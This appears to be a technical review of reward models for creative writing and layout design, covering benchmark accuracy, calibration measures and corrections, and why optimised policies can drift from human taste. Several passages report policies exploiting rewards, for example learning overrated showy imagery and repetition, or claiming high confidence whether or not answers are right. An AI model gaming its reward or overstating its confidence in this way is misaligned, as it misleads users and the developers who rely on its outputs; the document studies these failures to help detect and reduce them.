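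The researchers fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. It matched the human answer 51.9% of the time across the four options (left, right, "both good" and "both bad"), compared with 38.5% for the best general model, o3 with examples in its prompt. The lead was much smaller, 73.2% to 71.9%, when only left-or-right answers were counted. That comparison excludes any pair that either the person or the model being scored rated "both good" or "both bad", so the two models' figures cover different sets of pairs.

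The extra options matter for training because two equally bad layouts should receive similar scores, and a judge that always picks a winner will reward one of them arbitrarily. The general models had some ability to tell a better layout from a worse one but were poor at identifying pairs where people saw no clear winner.

Specialised models can beat much larger general ones in other areas too. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations. In 86% of cases, it picked the translation that human evaluators had rated higher, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Developers should therefore try a small model trained on labels for the task before paying for a large reasoning judge.

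### Whether reasoning improves the reward

Results on the two main writing tests seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes reward models more accurate. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason before choosing, about 29 points above the average for scalar reward models. Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

The 81.8% figure comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English. The three reward models in the test that reason before choosing average about 65% across both languages. One of the other two has the same number of parameters but scored only 56.8% in English. Reasoning alone therefore cannot explain the best model's result, and differences in the base model or its training may account for much of it. Ying and colleagues also found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the 14 general judges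 (r = 0.08).

In a more controlled comparison, Fein and colleagues trained models on the same story pairs to give either a verdict alone or an explanation followed by a verdict. GPT-4.1 wrote the training explanations, but it predicted the more popular story only about 70% of the time, so its explanations may often have missed what readers liked. Learning to imitate them could have pulled the reward model's accuracy towards GPT-4.1's. The accuracy lost by adding explanations may also depend on model size, since accuracy with explanations rose as models got larger, reaching 74%.

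The kind of judgement the model has to predict may also matter. Ying and colleagues' annotators scored creative quality under detailed written guidelines, which a model can work through step by step. Reddit users voted for whatever they enjoyed and may not have been able to say why. Neither study tested this explanation by collecting both kinds of label for the same stories.

LitBench offers the better evidence on whether adding reasoning helps a reward model, because it compared models trained on the same pairs. It shows that copied explanations can hurt, though reasoning learned another way might still help. Developers can find out for their own task by training the same base model with and without explanations and testing both versions on the same human labels.

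### From benchmark accuracy to training results

A high score on any of these tests does not guarantee a good training run. *From Accuracy to Robustness* showed this with a fine-tuned maths checker. This is partly because test pairs usually come from people or other language models, while during training the reward model must score the policy's own responses.

Fein and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate stories for 40 prompts, in sets of 64, and paired the stories their scalar model ranked highest and lowest in each set. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers compared each pair, and they chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. Differences in taste limit how high this figure could go, and the crowdworkers were not the Reddit voters whose judgement the model had learned. But a developer who had seen only the 78% test score would probably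 have expected a higher figure.

The same group tested a LitBench-trained reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of edited machine-written text. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Accuracy can also rise when the pairs come from a different source. The DesignSense model agreed with 73.2% of the labels on its own test set but 92.3% on layouts from a different generator, LayoutNUWA. The general models also did better on those layouts, so many of the pairs were probably easier. Accuracy depends on both the reward model and the pairs, so a developer could not use either number to predict how the model will perform on a new policy.

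Test pairs also tend to have a clear winner, because researchers remove close calls to get reliable labels. But training uses only the differences among one policy's responses to one prompt, and many of those responses are about equally good. A reward model that is right on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones would score 90% on a benchmark of only clear pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs among the policy's responses were clear, its accuracy on the policy's pairs would be 62% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 55%). Its accuracy would fall further if training made the policy's responses more alike.

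Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas training gives most weight to responses with unusually high scores. If 5% of a policy's responses contain a flourish that the reward model greatly overrates, those responses might barely affect the reward model's benchmark accuracy. But a group of 64 independent samples has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and the policy will then learn to use the flourish more often.

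A best-of-n test is closer to training because one model writes all the responses to each prompt. Xia and colleagues generated 16 stories for each of about 100 premises with Llama-3.1-70B, and human annotators ranked them. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, each of the two new models picked the worse story in fewer than 30% of cases. The Llama-based version did well despite scoring 61.4% on the main benchmark. The test measures how well a reward model chooses among stories from a fixed generator, so it cannot show what happens once a policy starts adapting to the reward.

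Gopal and colleagues then trained a layout generator, replacing its original judge with the DesignSense model. The generator's win rate rose from 14.3% to 18.0% with GPT-4o as the reference judge and from 15.5% to 18.4% with GPT-5. No humans judged these outputs. Two strong language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds less assurance than it might seem to. When Gehrmann asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether summaries were supported by their source articles, the two models agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. Both models did worse than a dedicated model.

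The layout experiment compared only two judges, too few to estimate how much an extra point of benchmark accuracy improves the trained model. A proper estimate needs many training runs that differ only in the reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses this design for science questions, changing the reward judge while keeping the policy, data, training settings and final evaluator fixed. Its final evaluator is GPT-4o, but the same design would need human raters for the final evaluation of creative work.

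Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks can fill the gap, because each developer's reward model reflects that developer's own applications and policies. A more relevant test before training is to sample several responses per prompt from the policy model and have the chosen raters compare them, including the close pairs that public benchmarks leave out. Even 300 such pairs give an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is enough to tell a reward model that is right 75% of the time from one that is close to guessing.

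## Measuring and correcting calibration

A reward model that picks the raters' choice 75% of the time may still give the wrong probabilities. Developers can check them with the same data they use to test accuracy: pairs of responses, the model's probability for each pair, and the raters' choices. They group the pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often raters agreed with the model.

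### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with one point for each group, or bin. Predicted probability is on the horizontal axis and observed frequency is on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, the points for predictions above 0.5 fall below the diagonal.

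Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, p_b is the bin's average prediction and o_b is the observed frequency. An ECE of 0.12 means that predictions miss the observed frequency in their bin by 12 percentage points on average.

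A reward model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. Suppose raters approve 63% of a policy's stories, and a reward model gives every story a score of 0.63. All the predictions fall in one bin, where the average prediction equals the approval rate, so the ECE is zero. But the policy can't learn from a score that is the same for every story.

The Brier score measures how far each prediction is from what actually happened:

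Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the predicted probability, and y_i is 1 if the rater chose the response and 0 if not. A lower score is better. A constant prediction of 0.63 has a Brier score of 0.233, and a model can beat that only by giving higher probabilities to the responses that raters approve more often. Both tools come from work on forecasting. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 1950 paper for the Brier score and a 1983 paper for the reliability diagram.

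Differences in taste limit how low the Brier score can go. If raters split 70–30 on a pair, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. A good reward model for creative writing will therefore have a much worse Brier score than a good one for maths. It is fairer to compare each model's score with that of a constant prediction on the same pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 pairs of stories and records how often human raters chose the story the model scored higher. The model's predictions take three values.

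| Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Gap | Prediction after correction | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | Under 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The ECE before correction is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. The model is overconfident, especially in its most confident predictions.

The correction in the table is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it is simply the difference between two scores:

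P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)/T)

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. In the example, a T of about 2.3 reduces the ECE to about 0.01. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method and notes that the best T is usually above 1, because neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found it the simplest of the methods tested and often the most effective. Developers should choose T on one set of labelled pairs and measure the ECE on another, because the correction will look better on the pairs used to choose it.

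The Brier score falls from 0.246 to 0.228, which is less impressive than the change in ECE because most of the score comes from variation in the raters' choices within each bin, which no temperature can change. The overall agreement rate in the example is 63%, and a model that made the same choices but gave each one a probability of 0.63 would score 0.233, better than the uncorrected model. The differences in confidence therefore made the score worse before correction, and they improve it slightly afterwards.

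### What rescaling cannot change

Temperature scaling never changes which response has the higher score, and neither did the rescaling that Gao and colleagues applied to their proxies. In the example, raters disagree with the model's choice on 37% of pairs both before and after the correction, but the correction makes the model's predicted error rate more accurate.

The effect on training can be even smaller. Dividing the scores of the four lighthouse drafts by 2.3 lowers the predicted probability that raters prefer A to D from 0.92 to 0.75. But training methods that divide by the standard deviation of the scores cancel this change, so the standardised advantages stay the same. If readers actually prefer D, the policy still learns to write more like A, and just as quickly.

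In methods that do not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages shrink by a factor of 2.3, which gives the KL penalty more relative weight, as if β had risen from 0.1 to 0.23. Training may stay closer to the starting model, but the reward model still ranks responses in the same order. Developers need to retrain or replace the reward model to change that order.

### Calibration of existing reward models

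Because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, the score for a single response is not a probability. Developers who want a probability need a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested skipping that step by applying the logistic function directly to the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to predict whether answers were correct. The predicted probability was 0.90 where only 47% of answers were correct, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.455.

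In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Each item has a prompt and four responses, one of which is labelled correct. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities that sum to 1, pooled the probabilities for all responses and calculated the ECE with ten bins. They used the benchmark's labels and did not collect new human judgements.

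Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in the first two categories, so a model's confidence can follow it more closely, whereas one small error can make a maths answer wrong. The correlation may not carry over to creative writing. A very accurate model can be both nearly certain and well calibrated when every item has a correct answer, but when raters split 60–40, a calibrated model has to stay uncertain however good it is.

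The paper's formula for the probabilities divides each raw score by the sum of all four scores. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so the formula would not always give valid probabilities. The researchers presumably took the exponential of each score first, as they do elsewhere in the paper.

Thies and colleagues also proved that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on longer rankings. If three stories are equally good, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. A model could give 1/3 to each of two opposite rankings and 1/12 to each of the other four. It would correctly predict 50% for every pair but overstate the probability of those two rankings by a factor of two. Developers who use a tournament or select the best of many responses should check calibration on groups as well as pairs.

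Another approach builds probabilities into the reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A further training method uses labels of absolute quality to push bad responses towards scores of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. A score of 8 then means a response is good, even without another to compare it with.

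The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, grouping its scores into the three quality levels. GPT-4o and humans had verified the labels. ECE fell from 26.7% for the original Qwen2.5-32B to 10.6% after the ordinal training and 5.2% with the quality labels. Accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%, so learning the task may account for much of the gain in calibration. The baseline was a general model without reward training, so the test does not show how the method's calibration compares with that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data.

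The same paper tested role-play, which is closer to creative writing. After training on a mixture of role-play and general data, its model gave the top score to a good response 55.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a Bradley–Terry model. These percentages measure how often each model picked a good response, not how well calibrated its scores were.

### Calibration while the policy trains

All of these figures come from fixed sets of responses. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that calibration on one distribution of examples may not hold on another. Training changes the distribution at every update, so on-policy calibration has to be measured on the policy's new responses.

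Agnihotri and Kapoor did this for maths and say they were the first to do so. They work for FuturixAI, which built the reward model they tested. The problems had reference answers, so a program could check every response without human raters.

Their reward model, FxAI-DM, is based on Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a problem and a response and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct, without writing an explanation. To reduce order effects, the researchers asked the question with "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaged the results. They then applied Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers where temperature scaling has one:

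r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the averaged probability, σ is the logistic function, a stretches or compresses the logits and b shifts them. The researchers fitted a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 on 1,024 labelled responses from four other models and kept both values fixed during training. These values turn a raw probability of 0.80 into 0.71. The abstract's figure of about a hundred labels for calibration refers to the offline tests, not the training runs.

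The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. It trained for 100 steps on problems from the MATH dataset, writing eight responses to each of 32 problems per step, or 25,600 responses in all. The researchers used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward differences affected the updates. They repeated the run with other rewards, keeping everything else the same.

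| Reward | Purpose of the comparison | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 72.2% |
| Random 0 or 1 | Effect of training without a useful reward | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | Same base model without FxAI-DM's special training | 75.5% |
| Calibrated FxAI-DM | Reward being tested | 76.8% |
| Answer key | Reward that is always correct | 76.9% |

The softmax judge used the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B assigned to the two option letters as the next token. It used the same prompt, averaging and calibration procedure as FxAI-DM. The random reward was an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at maths even with random rewards. Here it produced no significant gain, and FxAI-DM beat it by 4.0 percentage points, so the improvement came from the information FxAI-DM's reward carried about the answers.

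On the policy's own responses, FxAI-DM had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. Its Brier score was also better, at 0.077 against 0.106. Both judges' average rewards were below the policy's true accuracy, by 0.04 to 0.06 throughout the run for FxAI-DM and by 0.09 to 0.13 for the softmax judge. The policy showed no sign of learning to exploit FxAI-DM. Its average response grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but responses grew just as much when the answer key supplied the reward.

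Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.1). One reason is that in 57% of the groups, all eight responses were correct or all eight were incorrect, so the policy could learn little from them. In the remaining groups, the order of the scores mattered as well as their calibration. When only one of the eight responses was correct, FxAI-DM ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge.

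An offline comparison shows why ECE would not have revealed this difference. After the researchers calibrated both judges on the same 100 labels, the judges had almost equal ECEs on answers from other models (0.058 and 0.059). But FxAI-DM was correct more often and had a lower Brier score, at 0.184 compared with 0.222 for the softmax judge.

### Where the calibration failed

The reward became overconfident when the researchers trained the policy only on 1,758 hard problems, which the starting model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. FxAI-DM gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and ECE rose to 0.11. After 50 steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500. A policy trained on the same problems with the answer key scored 75.3%, but the difference was not significant.

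A change in the base rate probably explains much of the overconfidence. About 36% of the responses used to fit the Platt scaling were correct. The same correction made rewards too low on the full training set, where the policy succeeded in at least half its attempts on most problems, and left them too high on the hard problems, where far fewer attempts succeeded. A policy trained to write stories could cause the same problem by improving. If raters approved 40% of its early stories and now approve 70%, a correction fitted to the early stories may be wrong even if the reward model still ranks stories well.

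Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the overconfidence for the weaker training result, noting that correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and incorrect ones 0.41. This overstates the effect of overconfidence, because the reward in this experiment also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The reported averages imply a mean reward of about 0.46, well above the mean probability of 0.28, so intended partial credit made up much of the reward for incorrect answers.

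The correction did not always work in other subjects either. When fitted on maths, it lowered FxAI-DM's ECE in all four other areas tested, but the ECE for code was still 0.142. Refitting on 100 labelled code responses reduced that to 0.090. For the softmax judge, the correction fitted on maths made calibration worse in all four areas, and ECE on instruction-following rose from 0.199 to 0.300. A developer who fits a correction on product reviews should therefore test it again before using it for poetry.

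The training results come from one run per reward, on one small policy and one subject, with a judge about 15 times as large as the policy. They show that a reward can stay reasonably calibrated over 100 steps when the question has a correct answer, but they are weaker evidence that a reward that predicts preferences would do the same. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected responses, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 had better (lower) Brier scores than FxAI-DM, with 0.079 against 0.160 on one and 0.153 against 0.214 on the other.

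No comparable study of on-policy calibration seems to exist for creative writing or design. In the closest result, Fein and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with their reward model 56.4% of the time when comparing its highest- and lowest-ranked stories. A Bradley–Terry model would normally give such a pair a much higher probability, so the reward was probably overconfident on these stories, but the researchers did not report the predicted probabilities needed to calculate an ECE. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, warns that trained reward models can become outdated as the policy's writing moves away from their training data. It uses a prompted language model as the judge instead, but that judge's calibration could also change as the writing does.

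Labels are more expensive for stories than for maths, because a person must read each story to label it, whereas a program labelled all 25,600 maths responses. Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance differences between predictions and outcomes count as errors. With 300 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated reward would still have an ECE of roughly 0.06, compared with about 0.02 for 3,000 pairs. Developers with only a few hundred labels should use fewer bins and compare the measured ECE with what chance alone would produce.

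### Another meaning of reward calibration

Some researchers use "reward calibration" to mean correcting a reward that favours confident-sounding answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random confidence ratings to RewardBench responses, giving each response a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. One Llama-based reward model scored the high-confidence version higher for 97% of the good responses and 94% of the bad ones. A policy trained on this reward would learn to claim high confidence whether or not its answer was right.

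The researchers tested two corrections with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to score good responses higher when they express high confidence and bad responses higher when they express low confidence. After this training, the Llama-based reward model gave the high-confidence version the higher score for 64% of the good responses and 38% of the bad ones. Its accuracy on the original pairs fell only slightly.

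PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence rating, scores the remaining response and adjusts the result:

r = r₀ + 2 × (r₀ − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the reward model's score without the confidence rating, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the policy's stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward only when the response scores above m. Suppose m is 0.4 and the policy states a confidence of 0.9. The reward rises to 1.48 for a response that scores 1.0 and falls to −0.68 for one that scores −0.2.

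Leng and colleagues also report ECE, but theirs compares the policy's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Llama policy that reasoned before answering had an ECE of 0.257 after ordinary PPO, 0.191 after PPO-M and 0.155 after PPO-C. Its accuracy was also slightly higher with each correction. GPT-4o compared the answers with the reference solutions, and no human raters took part.

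These results show that the policy became better at stating how likely it was to be right, but not whether the reward model's probabilities matched raters' choices. PPO-C does not change the reward model, so the reward model's calibration on a fixed set of responses stays the same. For a story, where the policy states no confidence, PPO-C's formula leaves the reward unchanged.

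## Why a calibrated reward and human ratings can part

Suppose a reward model is calibrated on every prompt, so that responses with a score of 0.8 have an average human rating of 0.8, and the same holds at every other score. Any method that selects responses purely by score will then raise the average human rating exactly as much as it raises the average score. Ratings can still stall or fall in a real run, because training can break the conditions this result depends on, and calibration measured before the run won't reflect that change.

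### Why calibration should be enough

Take a single prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes response y, r(y) the response's score, and h(y) its average human rating, which here means the share of raters who approve of it. Selection by score multiplies each response's probability by a weight w that depends only on the score:

p(y) = q(y) × w(r(y))

To find the average rating after selection, group the responses by score. Let q(s) be the total starting probability of all the responses that score s. Because the reward is calibrated, their average rating is s, so:

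average rating = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ w(s) × q(s) × s = Σ p(y) r(y) = average score

Best-of-n sampling fits this description, since the highest score wins whatever the response contains. With many distinct scores, the weight is n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of responses that score lower. The exact solution to training with a KL penalty fits it too. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, which mostly generate images, gives the solution as a ratio between any two responses a and b:

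p(a) / p(b) = q(a) / q(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If a and b have the same score, they keep their starting odds, however small β is.

In an invented example, 50% of the starting policy's responses score 0.4, 30% score 0.6 and 20% score 0.8. The average score and average approval are both 0.54. With β at 0.2, the exact solution changes the shares to 18%, 29% and 53%, and both averages rise to 0.67. Lowering β further would raise both averages.

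A reward can select good responses without being fully calibrated. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n never gets worse as n grows if average true quality never falls as responses rise in the reward's ranking. A reward that scored every response 0.1 too high would therefore still select well. Ratings stall if average quality levels off towards the top of the ranking, and they can fall only if average quality declines somewhere on the way up.

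### Errors among rare high scores

Very high scores are rare before training, so errors among them have little effect on the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a developer labels 10,000 responses from the starting policy and 100 of them fall in the top bin. Those 100 have an average score of 0.95, but raters approve of only 60% of them. The bin adds 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035 to the ECE, which is too little to notice. If training continues until 80% of the policy's outputs fall in that bin, the same error adds 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28.

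Suppose also that the average score and approval were both about 0.65 before training, and that the other 20% of outputs now average 0.70 on both. Across all outputs, the average score has risen to 0.90 while approval has fallen to 0.62. The reward model has not changed, but the policy now mostly writes the kind of response that the reward model overrates.

It takes little optimisation to reach the top 1% of responses by reward. The chance that the best of n responces comes from that top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and 80% for n = 160. Best-of-160 has a KL divergence of 4.1, well within the range that Gao and colleagues studied. A small calibration set would probably miss the problem. Among 300 labelled responses, about three would come from the top 1%, and if raters truly approve of 60% of such responses, there is a 22% chance that they would approve of all three.

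Errors tend to be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses because a response can get a very high score either by being very good or by being greatly overrated by the reward model. Gui and colleagues work out which is more likely when each score is the true quality plus a random error and quality has an upper limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score still indicates high quality, and best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, the gains level off. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error, and the selected response eventually becomes no better than one picked at random.

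This analysis assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad responses. If they are larger for bad ones, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n selection worse than choosing at random. In one such simulation, selection failed even though the reward ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Creative writing might have this problem, since an ornate but empty story could be harder to score reliably than a plain one, though the simulations do not test that.

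Such failures were uncommon on real responses. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. They measured quality by correctness, without using human preferences. The highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all six in programming. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct answer 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

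Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a measure of the top scores did, so a developer who checked accuracy on each task would probably have had some warning. But 32 responses are too few to show what happens in the top 1%, and training may well push the policy into that range. Subjective tasks might also behave differently from tasks with a correct answer.

The analysis also helps explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured at large n. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so the decline must have come from how the proxy ranked the policy's responses, with gold scores falling towards the top of the ranking.

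### A changed mix at the same score

A reward can also be calibrated at every score before training and then become miscalibrated because different responses start to receive those scores. In this invented example, two kinds of response both score 0.8.

| Responses that score 0.8 | Approval | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 90% | 75% | 10% |
| Showy work | 50% | 25% | 90% |
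| Average approval | | 80% | 54% |

More labels from the starting policy would have exposed the error among rare high scores, but they would not help here, because raters approved of 80% of the responses that scored 0.8, as the reward predicted. The developer would have had to separate showy responses from sound ones and check the approval rate in each group to see the risk in advance.

Selection purely by score cannot cause this change, because responses with equal scores keep their starting odds. Gradient training can, because it adjusts the policy's parameters and does not directly reweight its responses. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number z(y) for each response, where raising z(y) makes that response more likely. The gradient of the average score is then:

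∂(average score) / ∂z(y) = p(y) × (r(y) − average score)

The size of each change depends on both the response's score and its current probability, p(y). If two responses have the same above-average score, the more probable one gains more probability, so the gap between them widens.

Suppose half of the policy's responses score 0.8 and the other half score 0.4. The high-scoring half consists of one stock showy draft with a probability of 12.5% and 75 different sound drafts with a probability of 0.5% each. All 76 have the same advantage, but the first update raises the stock draft's parameter 25 times as much as that of any sound draft. With enough further training and no KL penalty, the stock draft makes up more than 90% of the responses that score 0.8. (These numbers are also invented.)

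Language models share parameters across prompts, which can strengthen the effect. Ending every paragraph on a striking image works for almost any story, so every batch of training data can reinforce the habit, but a well-built plot has to suit its prompt. For example, a simplified policy might have one parameter for showy imagery in all stories and a separate plot parameter for each of 1,000 prompts. If each update uses 32 prompts, the imagery parameter changes at every step, while each plot parameter changes about once in 31 steps.

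These toy policies show how the mix can shift, but not how much it does in practice. With a KL penalty, a fully flexible policy would eventually return to the original odds between responses with the same score. A run that stops early won't reach that point, and a model with shared parameters may be unable to reach it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, lists repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the signs that a policy is exploiting its reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor found a related failure, overconfidence on hard maths problems, but in their study the responses changed because of the prompts they chose.

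### Labels that measure something else

The derivation covers only the ratings the reward was built to predict. If the labels came from lay readers who spent a few seconds on each story, good calibration gives no information about what editors would think. Suppose the two groups respond as follows, again with invented figures.

| Score | Original raters who approve | Editors who approve |
|---|---|---|
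| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% |

If training moves the policy's typical score from 0.5 to 0.9, approval among the original raters rises from 50% to 90%, but approval among editors falls from 50% to 35%. The reward stays perfectly calibrated to the original raters, even on the policy's newest outputs. More labels from those raters would not help, because the reward already predicts their approval rate correctly.

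Real groups of readers can disagree this much. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers preferred AI writing that readers from writing programmes strongly rejected. However, both groups judged finished excerpts, and the study did not track their opinions over the course of a model's training.

Critics of AI fiction have described a style that may have come from this kind of gap. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses stories by R1, a model DeepSeek trained in early 2025, and by an experimental OpenAI model for fiction. It draws on an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who called the models' flashy phrases "eyeball kicks" because they catch the reader's attention immediately. In one example, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound lies "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". In another, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet. Another critic, Coagulopath, noticed that the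 models kept reusing a few images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and joining something abstract to something concrete.

According to Astral Codex Ten, both models were probably trained on ratings from people with little preparation for the task. Such raters would give high ratings to phrases that sound literary at first but mean very little. If so, a reward model could have predicted its raters' judgements accurately while careful readers grew to dislike the resulting writing.

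The essay is criticism and conjecture, with no data on who rated the stories, how long they took or whether their approval rose during training. A changed mix could also produce showy prose, but in that case the original raters would dislike the new stories too. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by showing those raters the current stories under the original conditions.

Users may also tire of a style that raters liked. Astral Codex Ten finds some of R1's imagery mostly fine, but grating when it appears every three sentences. A rater who reads one story may see a device once or twice, while a regular user sees it in story after story.

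### Sameness across many outputs

A developer may want a model's stories to differ from one another, but a human rating of a single story cannot measure that variety. The derivation shows only that the average rating of individual responses follows the average score. However accurate a reward is, it does not account for variety if it scores responses one at a time.

Accurate scores can make outputs more alike. Suppose readers approve of one plot 80% of the time and another 79% of the time, the reward predicts both figures exactly, and the starting policy writes the two plots equally often. Under the exact KL solution with β at 0.1, the policy writes the first plot 1.1 times as often as the second. With β at 0.001, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often. The second plot then almost disappears, while average approval rises only from the starting policy's 79.5% to almost 80%.

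Reward models also give different scores to responses that people consider about equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less well with the average human rating when responses were similar in quality or raters disagreed about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations weaken when quality varies less. But if a reward model's ranking of several good responses is partly arbitrary, training will favour the same kinds of response across thousands of outputs.

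Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, measured creativity ratings and diversity for the same stories. Each story went through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Different people handled the stages in one condition, and separate instances of GPT-4 Turbo handled them in another. Four people from a separate group of 227 non-experts rated each story's creativity from 1 to 7. To measure diversity, the researchers converted the stories into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared stories written from the same prompt. A higher diversity value means the stories differ more.

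| Authors | Average creativity rating | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.35 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 5.10 | 0.19 |

Each rater saw only eight stories, drawn from different chains of authors, so the raters had little chance to notice how alike the AI stories were. Two of the AI chains produced nearly the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Even a perfectly calibrated reward trained on these ratings would push a policy towards stories like these.

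In another condition, a person wrote the plan and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. Raters scored these stories as highly as the all-AI ones, but the stories were more diverse. Stories can therefore earn high ratings without being alike, and a reward that predicted only the ratings would not favour the more varied set. The study used an old model, only four prompts and a fairly low sampling temperature, which may account for part of the gap in diversity. It also didn't train a policy, so it can't show that a learned reward caused the sameness.

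Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found a similar gap with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took writing prompts and human stories from Reddit and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Judges then chose which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story.

Human judges assessed 100 of these sets, using stories from six of the models. When a model had written the reference, they chose a different model's story over a human one as more similar to it 91% of the time. In 11 of the sets, a human had written the reference, and the judges still chose the model's story over another human's 73% of the time. This suggests that model plots resemble a kind of average human plot. Eleven sets are too few to rely on, but a much larger automated comparison of embeddings had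 similar results. For most models, a story was closer to another story by the same model in 80% to 90% of comparisons, compared with 31% for human stories.

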